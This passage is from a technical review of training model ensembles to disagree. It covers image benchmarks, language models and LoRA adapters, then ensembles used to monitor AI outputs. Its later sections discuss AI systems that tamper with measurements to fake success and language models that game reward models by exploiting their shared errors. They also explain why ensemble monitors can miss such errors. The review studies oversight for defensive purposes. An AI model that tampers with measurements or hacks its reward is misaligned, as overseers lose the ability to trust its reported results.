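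It is also doubtful that the disagreement loss caused most of the improvement. In another set of runs with five members, comparing random pairs gave 42.4% accuracy on ImageNet-A, but comparing all pairs gave 37.6%, no better than a single network. Rubinstein and colleagues mention that random pairing sometimes produced diversity and better performance without the disagreement loss. With a ResNet-18 instead of the transformer, the method and random starts scored within 0.2 points of each other on all five test sets.

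The results for detecting unfamiliar images show even more clearly that diversity does not guarantee accuracy. Rubinstein and colleagues score an image by taking the highest probability that any member gives to each class and adding these up. The score is 1 when two members agree completely and nearly 2 when they confidently choose different classes. In one ensemble, tuned to detect corrupted images, the five members gave five different answers to almost every image. It was the best in the comparison at this task, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was 1.0%. A version tuned to detect unfamiliar objects gave an average of 1.36 different answers per image and was 82.9% accurate.

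Hard images are unlikely to help against a shortcut that predicts every label. In MNIST-CIFAR, the hard images for a model that reads the digits would be those with badly written digits, and making members disagree about them would not help them learn about cars and trucks. The original Waterbirds suits the approach better because it contains some labelled birds on the wrong background. There, an ensemble of four reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.6%, compared with 78.3% for both DivDis and D-BAT and 72.0% for ordinary training. If the user could pick the best member, DivDis did better, at 87.2% against 83.5%.

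### Blocking the directions an earlier network used

Yunis also avoids target data, but acts on the weights instead of the predictions. His method relies on the singular value decomposition, which splits a layer's weight matrix into separate input directions and ranks them by how strongly the layer responds to each. He assumes that a network's most important features lie along the strongest directions, and trains a series of networks as follows:

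1. Train a network on the source data until it converges.
2. For every layer except the last, add its three strongest input directions to a list.
3. Start a new network from random weights. At every training step, remove the part of the gradient that lies along the listed directions, and do the same to the weights.
4. Repeat for up to 50 rounds.

For example, two linear models might each have one input for the digit and one for the object. If the first model has weights (1, 0), the blocked direction is the digit. A gradient of (−1, −1) for the second model becomes (0, −1), so only its weight on the object can grow.

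On MNIST-CIFAR, this worked for a fully connected network with four layers. The strongest directions in the first network's first layer were clearly digit detectors. Networks in the middle rounds used finer details of the digits, and later ones used the objects. Replacing the objects with objects from the other class had no effect in the first round, but in late rounds it made more than 60% of the answers wrong.

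The networks learned this without unlabelled images and without anyone naming the shortcut. But error on ordinary test images rose over the rounds, and someone would still have to decide which network to keep. The networks' internal features improved less clearly. A linear classifier that used the middle layers of five late networks distinguished cars from trucks with 69.3% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for five early ones, but the late result varied by about four points between repetitions.

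The matrix structure was essential. When Yunis treated all the weights as one long vector and blocked directions in that space, the networks did not learn the objects. With so many weights, a new network can avoid the blocked direction and still detect the same feature.

### Penalising similar representations

For a larger test, Yunis trained ResNet-18s on small ImageNet photographs and tested how useful their features were for CIFAR-100. He froze the ten members of each ensemble, joined their features together and trained a linear classifier on them with CIFAR-100 labels:

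| Source of the features | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 0.251 ± 0.006 |
| Ten networks, random starts | 0.298 ± 0.004 |
| Ten networks, blocked directions | 0.304 ± 0.003 |
| Ten networks, penalty on similar representations | 0.357 ± 0.003 |

The wide network's features were less useful than those of the ten smaller networks, even though it had 181 million parameters and they had about 110 million in total. Blocking directions added only 0.006 to the result for random starts. Yunis suspects that the new networks learned the same features in a different arrangement, just as swapping two hidden units changes a network's weights but not the function it computes.

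He therefore turned to centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks relate the images in a batch to one another. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its representation. After centring these lists, CKA multiplies every pair of them together to get a table K for one network and a table L for the other. The similarity is then

CKA = sum of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(sum of Kᵢⱼ² × sum of Lᵢⱼ²)

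Reordering a network's units does not change its table, so it does not lower CKA. (The formula printed in the thesis compares features instead of images, and reordering can change its result. It is probably a misprint, since Yunis chose CKA because reordering does not affect it.) Measured by CKA, networks trained with blocked directions were about as similar to one another as networks from random starts.

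In the penalty method, Yunis trains members one after another. For each batch, he picks one earlier member at random and adds the CKA between it and the new member, averaged over several middle layers, to the new member's loss. This raised accuracy from 0.298 to 0.357, a gain far larger than the variation between the five repetitions.

The gain is impressive but narrow. Yunis used only 10 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and reported the best result after trying different layers and penalty strengths. The test also measures whether members' features are useful to a classifier that has new labels, not whether the members' own predictions correct one another's errors.

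The experiment also doesn't contain a shortcut that predicts every label, and the penalty could be less helpful when there is one. Suppose one model represents each image by 1 or −1 according to its digit, and another does the same for its object. Their CKA is 0 if all four combinations of digit and object are equally common, but 1 on MNIST-CIFAR's source images, where digit and object always match. Two models that both use the digit would also have a CKA of 1. Real representations contain more detail, such as the thickness of a digit or the colour of a car, so the penalty could still separate them, but it would not specifically favour a pair in which one model uses the digit and the other uses the object.

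### Small language models

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Yunis trained ensembles of six transformers, each with eight layers, on BabiStories, a collection of simple stories. He then measured cross-entropy on Simple English Wikipedia, which has similar vocabulary but different topics. As with images, the ensemble of small models did better on the new data than one wider model.

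None of the diversity methods clearly improved on random starts:

| Method | Cross-entropy on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Random starts | 7.68 |
| Penalty on similar representations, five versions | 7.69 to 7.72 |
| Negative correlation learning, three versions | 7.66 to 7.69 |
| Extra weight on tokens an earlier member predicted badly, two versions | 7.65 to 7.66 |
| Extra weight on tokens an earlier member was unsure about, two versions | 7.65 |

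The largest improvement is 0.03, and most results vary by about 0.02 between repetitions. Yunis also reports both 7.65 and 7.68 for what seems to be the same ensemble with equal weights. Weighting members by their uncertainty or by their distance from the ensemble did not help either.

To find out why the representation penalty failed, Yunis compared the members' gradients as well as their representations. These gradients indicate how each layer's output would have to change to predict the next token better. In the image networks, the penalty made both representations and gradients less alike. In the language models, the representations became less alike, but the gradients stayed as similar as before. Yunis concludes that the language models satisfied the penalty by rearranging information internally, while their predictions hardly changed. He thinks the image networks had spare capacity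 to differ because there were few classes, while language modelling uses more of a model's capacity.

This is plausible, but similar gradients do not prove that predictions are similar. With cross-entropy, the gradient at the logits equals the predicted probabilities, minus 1 for the correct token. Suppose two models both give the correct token a probability of 0.2, and each spreads the rest evenly over 100 other tokens, none of them shared. Their gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although the models disagree completely about the likely alternatives. Comparing the predicted probabilities directly would be more conclusive.

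The test was also very hard for these models. A cross-entropy of 7.68 means they typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 2,200. Results from models this unsure may not apply to larger ones trained on broad collections of text. The language results come from one thesis and one pair of datasets, so they are weak evidence that diversity losses can never help language models.

### How disagreement changes with model size

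In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) studied much larger models by making 72 comparisons among public ones, including the Pythia, DataDecide and Qwen families. They also trained small character-level models of their own. Their main measure, which they call spread, is the Jensen gap for an ensemble that averages log probabilities.

Spread fell slowly as models grew, in proportion to N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ was between 0.08 and 0.20. For one DataDecide family, γ was 0.162, so models with ten times as many parameters had 31% less spread. This agrees with Abe and colleagues' finding that stronger networks are less diverse.

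But the loss from errors that members share, which an ensemble cannot recover, fell faster. In the same family, it fell by 42% for every tenfold increase in size. If spread started as half of the avoidable loss, it would make up about 54% after a tenfold increase. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that ensembles become more competitive with single models at larger sizes. The size of this effect depends on an estimate of how much of the loss is unavoidable. In most of their comparisons, a single larger model still had a lower loss than an ensemble with the same total number of parameters or the same training compute.

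They also tried a diversity penalty modelled on negative correlation learning. It increased spread at every model size, but the members became worse by nearly as much, so the ensemble gained little. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the penalty "pointless" for this reason. Unlike Yunis's representation penalty, it clearly changed the predictions.

No published work appears to have tested disagreement training on language models as large as today's frontier systems. The comparisons of large public models measure differences that arose without a diversity loss, and they do not show whether disagreement on well-chosen target texts could separate an intended feature from a shortcut.

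### Members that share a pretrained model

Pretraining several large language models is so expensive that most practical ensembles start from one. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the effect on diversity by training character-level models together up to some point and then continuing each with the data in a different order. Compared with fully independent runs, the share of spread lost was approximately

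0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

| Shared fraction of training | Spread lost |
|---|---|
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 82% |

Even briefly sharing the start of training therefore removes much of the variety among members. Changing the data order in independent runs added only about 4% to their spread, so seeing the same data at first is probably not the cause.

Many teams fine-tune a shared model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and adds a small correction BA, where B and A are narrow matrices. The inner dimension they share, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable weights instead of 16.8 million.

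Adapters reduced diversity further. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues branched models after five eighths of training, pairs of adapters had a quarter to half the spread of pairs in which all the weights kept training. By the formula above, that is roughly 8% to 15% of the spread of independent models. Raising the adapters' rank to half the model's width still gave less than half the spread of full training. But these adapters continued ordinary language modelling, and adapters fine-tuned on a new task could differ more.

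Developers can recover some variety through the adapters' size and training data. *POETS* (2026) trains several adapters on one language model to guide a search for better solutions. The adapters' predictions diverged steadily more as their rank rose from 16 to 256, and the searches went best at ranks 128 and 256. Giving each adapter a different random weighting of the training data was also important for diversity. In image segmentation, *ST-LoRA* (2026) found that adapters were less diverse than fully trained members on every measure when neither were trained on altered images. Randomly altering the training images made both more diverse and brought the adapters' diversity close to that of the fully trained members.

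Some work goes further and encourages adapters to differ. *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (2025) runs several adapters in parallel inside one model to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. It reports substantial gains in reliability with 1.1 times the response time and almost no extra pretraining. Its argument resembles the variance formula for averaged errors. However, the measurements by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that adapters are usually less independent than separately pretrained models, and needing little extra time and training does not by itself show otherwise.

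A shared base makes it easier to combine members, because developers can average the adapters' weights. *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025) merged eight adapters for Llama2-7B and another eight for Llama3-8B. On commonsense questions, each merged model was more accurate than the best of its eight adapters, and it took no more time or memory to run than a model with one adapter. But if one adapter had learned the intended feature and another the shortcut, the user could no longer choose between them after merging.

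## Using disagreement-trained models to check AI outputs

AI systems increasingly produce work that people cannot easily check, such as long programs or plans whose effects take months to appear. One proposal is to have an ensemble check it. Developers would train every member on the outputs that people can label and apply a disagreement loss to the rest. If the members still agree about an output, their agreement might be evidence that they are right. People can then review the outputs on which the members disagree. Daniels and colleagues hope that future work will use ACE this way to monitor AI systems that their developers do not fully trust.

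### How much agreement is worth

Suppose two members judge whether outputs are acceptable, and each is wrong about 10% of them. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of outputs and both are right on 81%. They agree on 82%, and 1/82 of those shared verdicts, or 1.2%, are wrong. An error correlation of ρ adds ρ × 0.1 × 0.9 to both shares, so with ρ = 0.5 they become 5.5% and 85.5%:

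| Error rate of each member | Error correlation | Members agree | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 82% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 91% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 20% | 0 | 68% | 5.9% |

The last row shows that if disagreement training removes a correlation of 0.5 but doubles each member's error rate, agreement is about as reliable as before, and the members agree on far fewer outputs.

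The reliability of agreement also depends on whether the members accept or reject an output. Suppose 1% of outputs are unacceptable, and two members each misjudge 10% of acceptable outputs and 10% of unacceptable ones, independently. Only about 1 in 8,000 of the outputs they both accept is unacceptable, but 55% of those they both reject are acceptable, because acceptable outputs are so much more common.

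Ordinary language models' errors are far from independent. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models that found substantial dependence between their errors, and notes that using models from different companies does not guarantee independence. In a multiple-choice test described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

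Requiring all 15 models to agree would have been a stricter test than requiring a majority. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 can have agreed on a wrong answer for at most 1.6%. That limit may be low partly because weak models guessed correctly, though, and a panel with many weak models would rarely be unanimous.

### What the argument assumes

A unanimous verdict can be reliable even if the members' errors are not independent. If one member is always right, the verdict is never wrong, however similar the other members are. The argument for trusting unanimous verdicts is therefore strongest when one member has learned the intended hypothesis, but agreement cannot confirm that one has. Training sometimes fails to find that hypothesis, as happened with DivDis on the four-picture images.

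In practice, even a member that has learned the intended hypothesis makes mistakes. If it is wrong on 5% of outputs and all members agree on half of the outputs, up to 10% of the unanimous verdicts could be wrong. To catch these mistakes, other members have to disagree with it on the outputs it gets wrong. But training creates disagreement only on the kinds of output available at the time, so the members won't have been trained to disagree about a new kind of mistake made by a newer AI system.

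The source labels must also be sound, because every member has to fit them and disagreement training cannot correct their errors. Suppose the people who label answers regularly mistake confident false statements for true ones. A member that predicts what these people will say fits all the labels, so it has a lower source loss than a member that predicts the truth. Training therefore pushes every member towards the labellers' mistake, and the disagreement loss only spreads members out among hypotheses that share it. Random labelling errors do less harm, because no simple rule predicts them.

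More members do not help with a shared error. Suppose faulty labels make every member wrong on the same 5% of outputs, and each member also makes independent mistakes that bring its total error rate to 10%:

| Members | All agree | Wrong when all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 91% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 77% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 8.3% |
| 20 | 37% | 13.4% |

A second member filters out most independent mistakes. After that, each new member mainly reduces the number of correct unanimous verdicts by disagreeing with them, while the shared errors always remain unanimous. With 20 members, a unanimous verdict is wrong more often than a single member's verdict.

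Training data could easily introduce biases of this kind. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models, which predict people's preferences, favour or penalise text typical of particular language models, and found statistically significant correlations. One possible cause is that language models wrote many of the training responses, so reward models may learn to prefer a familiar style.

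Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show why unlabelled data cannot reveal a shared error. Each member's score is the true value plus an error, so adding any amount to the true value and subtracting it from every error leaves all the scores unchanged. If two members score an output 6 and 8, the true value could be 7, with errors of −1 and 1, or 4, with errors of 2 and 4. The errors differ by 2 in both cases, so the scores determine that difference but not the error the members share.

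A few correct labels can settle such questions. Li and Cai study how many correct labels it takes to weight several weak models well when their labels are used to train one student model. In the worst case, the extra error from choosing imperfect weights is proportional to (m − 1)/n for m weak models and n correct labels, however many features the student uses. Their theory covers squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on the training labels, and they tested it only on synthetic data. The new labels have to come from a better source than the old ones, since the same people would probably repeat their mistakes.

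### Detecting tampered measurements

The closest test of the proposal so far concerns measurement tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI system whose developers cannot observe the outcome they want, so they rely on several measurements. The system might make all the measurements look good without achieving the outcome, and the task is to tell real successes from faked ones.

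The Diamond in a Vault dataset consists of short Python programs. A vault starts with a diamond inside, and a "protector" and a "robber" then change its contents or code. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In one faked success, the diamond is gone, but a rock provides the right hardness and altered code produces the right shine and description.

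For Generated Stories, GPT-4 wrote stories about AI systems with a profit target. It also predicted whether the company would really have the money and what an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records.

Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements are always correct, and an untrusted part that includes faked successes. In the trusted part, the measurements are all positive if and only if the outcome happened. The measurements are therefore a shortcut that predicts every label there, which makes the task suitable for ACE, which trains two heads to disagree selectively.

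Daniels and colleagues trained only one direction of disagreement. When the outcome really happens, the measurements are almost always positive, so the two hypotheses differ only when the measurements are positive and the outcome did not happen. ACE selected the untrusted examples that best fitted this pattern and trained one head to answer "no" on them and the other to answer "yes". They therefore didn't need target labels to choose between the heads, because the intended detector is the one that answers "no" when the heads disagree. They assumed that at least 10% of the untrusted examples were faked successes, which was close to the true share.

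They scored each method by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure as the AUC in earlier sections. Here it equals the probability that a randomly chosen real success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen faked one. If two real successes score 0.9 and 0.6 and two faked ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the real success scores higher in three of the four real-faked pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

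Daniels and colleagues used CodeGen-350M, a code model with 350 million parameters, for Diamond in a Vault and Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion, for Generated Stories. They averaged the results over eight random seeds. On Diamond in a Vault, ACE came within 1% AUROC of the best method. On Generated Stories, it scored well above the two simple baselines but below the best method. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but scored lower than ACE, especially on Generated Stories.

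The best method, probing for evidence of tampering, reached 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories. It trains a small classifier to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones with contradictory measurements, using the internal features of a model that predicts the measurements. In Roger and colleagues' own experiments, the method scored about 0.95 and 0.86. Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in the measurement-predicting model explain the gap, and they warn against comparing scores between papers. A 1% difference is therefore too small to separate ACE from the best method on the vault.

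The probing method depends on failed tampering because it uses contradictory measurements, which usually mean that the AI system fooled some measurements but not others. ACE treated the untrusted examples as unlabelled and did not use contradictions, so Daniels and colleagues suggest that it could be useful against a system that never leaves traces of a failed attempt. The idea is reasonable, but their experiments do not test it. A better test would use two other datasets that Roger and colleagues built, in which failed tampering leaves no strong evidence.

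The experiments also leave larger questions open, because the models were tiny compared with today's leading systems and no AI system had learned to tamper. The faked successes came from hand-written templates or instructions to GPT-4, so a detector could succeed by recognising patterns that a real system would not repeat. Nothing in the data adapted to the detector. The trusted labels were correct by construction, so the experiments did not test what happens when people mislabel the easy cases.

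Daniels and colleagues also point out that the untrusted examples are harder than the trusted ones even without tampering, so the heads might disagree about difficult examples instead of tampered ones.

Tampering may also be much rarer in practice than in the vault's untrusted training examples, which contain one faked success for every four real ones. Suppose a detector flags 90% of faked successes and 5% of real ones. With the vault's proportions, 82% of its flags would be correct. If only one success in 1,000 were fake, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. The AUROC would be the same in both cases, and ACE's assumed minimum of 10% would be far too high in the second case.

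### Supervising stronger models with weaker ones

The models that check or label an AI system's work may be less capable than the system itself. Researchers study this problem as weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trains on a weaker model's labels and sometimes becomes more accurate than its supervisor. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that simple versions of this training often fail when the data change, leaving the strong model worse than its weak supervisors.

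Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak models and learns to weight them while it trains the strong one. They report that it beat the alternatives by over 30% on shifted data in image classification, text classification and preference tasks, and that it gave more weight to the more accurate weak models. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combines weak language models token by token and reports significant gains on both familiar and shifted data.

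These results support using several supervisors but do not show that training supervisors to disagree helps. RAVEN's gain comes from learning how much weight to give each supervisor, and EnsemW2S trains its weak models on human-level labelled data. Daniels and colleagues list weak-to-strong supervision among the future uses of ACE, but apparently no one has published an experiment testing this use.

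In Li and Cai's theory, the most useful supervisors for a student need not be the most accurate. A student ignores errors that it cannot represent and copies the rest. In one of their examples, the weak models' average squared error is 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. An ensemble that is good at checking outputs may therefore not be the best one for producing training labels.

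### Ensembles of reward models

Ensembles that judge AI outputs are most commonly made up of reward models. A developer trains a reward model on human comparisons of responses, then uses reinforcement learning to adjust a language model so that its responses get higher rewards. Beyond some point the responses can get worse while the reward keeps rising, because the language model has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

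Agreement is weaker evidence here because training searches for responses that the members overrate. Suppose a random bad response has a 1% chance of fooling every member. If the language model tries 100 independent bad responses, the chance that at least one fools them all is 63%.

The ensembles that need the least compute and memory add several heads to one network. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten heads on a frozen Gemma-2B model. The heads have 20,480 trainable weights in total, and the ensemble takes up about 9 gigabytes instead of the 90 that ten separate models would need. But every head has to use the same features. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a more flexible design that gives each member its own low-rank adapter and head. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which adapters were more effective than heads against reward hacking.

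Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* that separate pretraining produces more variety than separate fine-tuning alone. They pretrained five T5 language models from different random seeds at each of three sizes, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time in two of the tasks. Ensembles of five models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles whose models differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than a single model.

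But all the members still shared some mistakes, and the language models learned to exploit them. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for overall quality. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, trained five adapters directly for diversity. Each adapter has a matrix that determines which input directions it responds to. They stacked the five matrices and rewarded a high ratio of the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) to the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). If two adapters each have one direction of length 1, the ratio is 1 when the directions are the same and about 1.41 when they are perpendicular.

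This encourages adapters to use different inputs, but it doesn't require them to give different rewards. The diversity term added little to the accuracy of the reward models on held-out comparisons:

| Base model | Full fine-tuning, one model | Five adapters | Five adapters with diversity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-330M | 69.4% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Llama2-7B | 68.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

In reinforcement learning, training on the average reward of the diverse ensemble still led to significant overoptimisation. When Zhai and colleagues subtracted a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the members' rewards, the overoptimisation disappeared in the summarisation task. They measured overoptimisation with a larger reward model that stood in for human preferences.

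The penalty clearly mattered, but the diversity term's contribution is uncertain because Zhai and colleagues report no reinforcement learning run that combines the penalty with an ordinary adapter ensemble. They do show that the diverse ensemble's uncertainty rose gradually as the language model moved away from its starting point, while the ordinary ensemble's rose quickly at first, which made good responses harder to distinguish from overoptimised ones. In the summarisation task, the larger reward model also supplied the training labels, so the experiment could not reveal errors from human labellers.

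The measured uncertainty may also include faked diversity. Zhai and colleagues applied the preference loss to the members' average reward, so their individual rewards can contain offsets that cancel out. Comparisons also determine only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a member's rewards for a prompt doesn't change its loss. Such constants increase the standard deviation without reflecting any doubt about a particular response. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this with a small penalty that keeps the rewards for each pair of responses centred near zero.

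Even a perfect measure of disagreement would miss shared errors. Suppose three members score three responses, and the third response is padded with impressive but empty text:

| Response | Members' rewards | Average | Average minus standard deviation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Disputed | 5, 3, 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Padded | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Subtracting the standard deviation or taking the lowest reward stops the disputed response from beating the good one, but the padded response wins under every rule. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that taking the lowest reward prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. It adds that this rule is so conservative that it can reduce performance. Zhai and colleagues similarly warn that their penalty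 may discourage good but unusual responses.

Newer experiments with several evaluators have run into the same limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the judgements of an ensemble of models instead of known answers. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved at first but fell with longer training, even as the ensemble's reward kept rising. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) pools the answers of several models to decide which answer to reward. It argues that this reduces errors specific to one model, but an error common to all of them would still earn a reward.

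None of these newer experiments appears to isolate the effect of training evaluators to disagree, so Zhai and colleagues' results are still the most direct evidence for reward models. Diversity losses have also produced only limited gains in language models, which is another reason for caution.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) excludes from training the responses on which its judges disagree most. This makes the reward more reliable, but the paper warns that it could also exclude cases where one judge detects a safety problem that the others miss. A developer who uses an ensemble to look for such problems should therefore send disputed responses to a person instead of discarding them.
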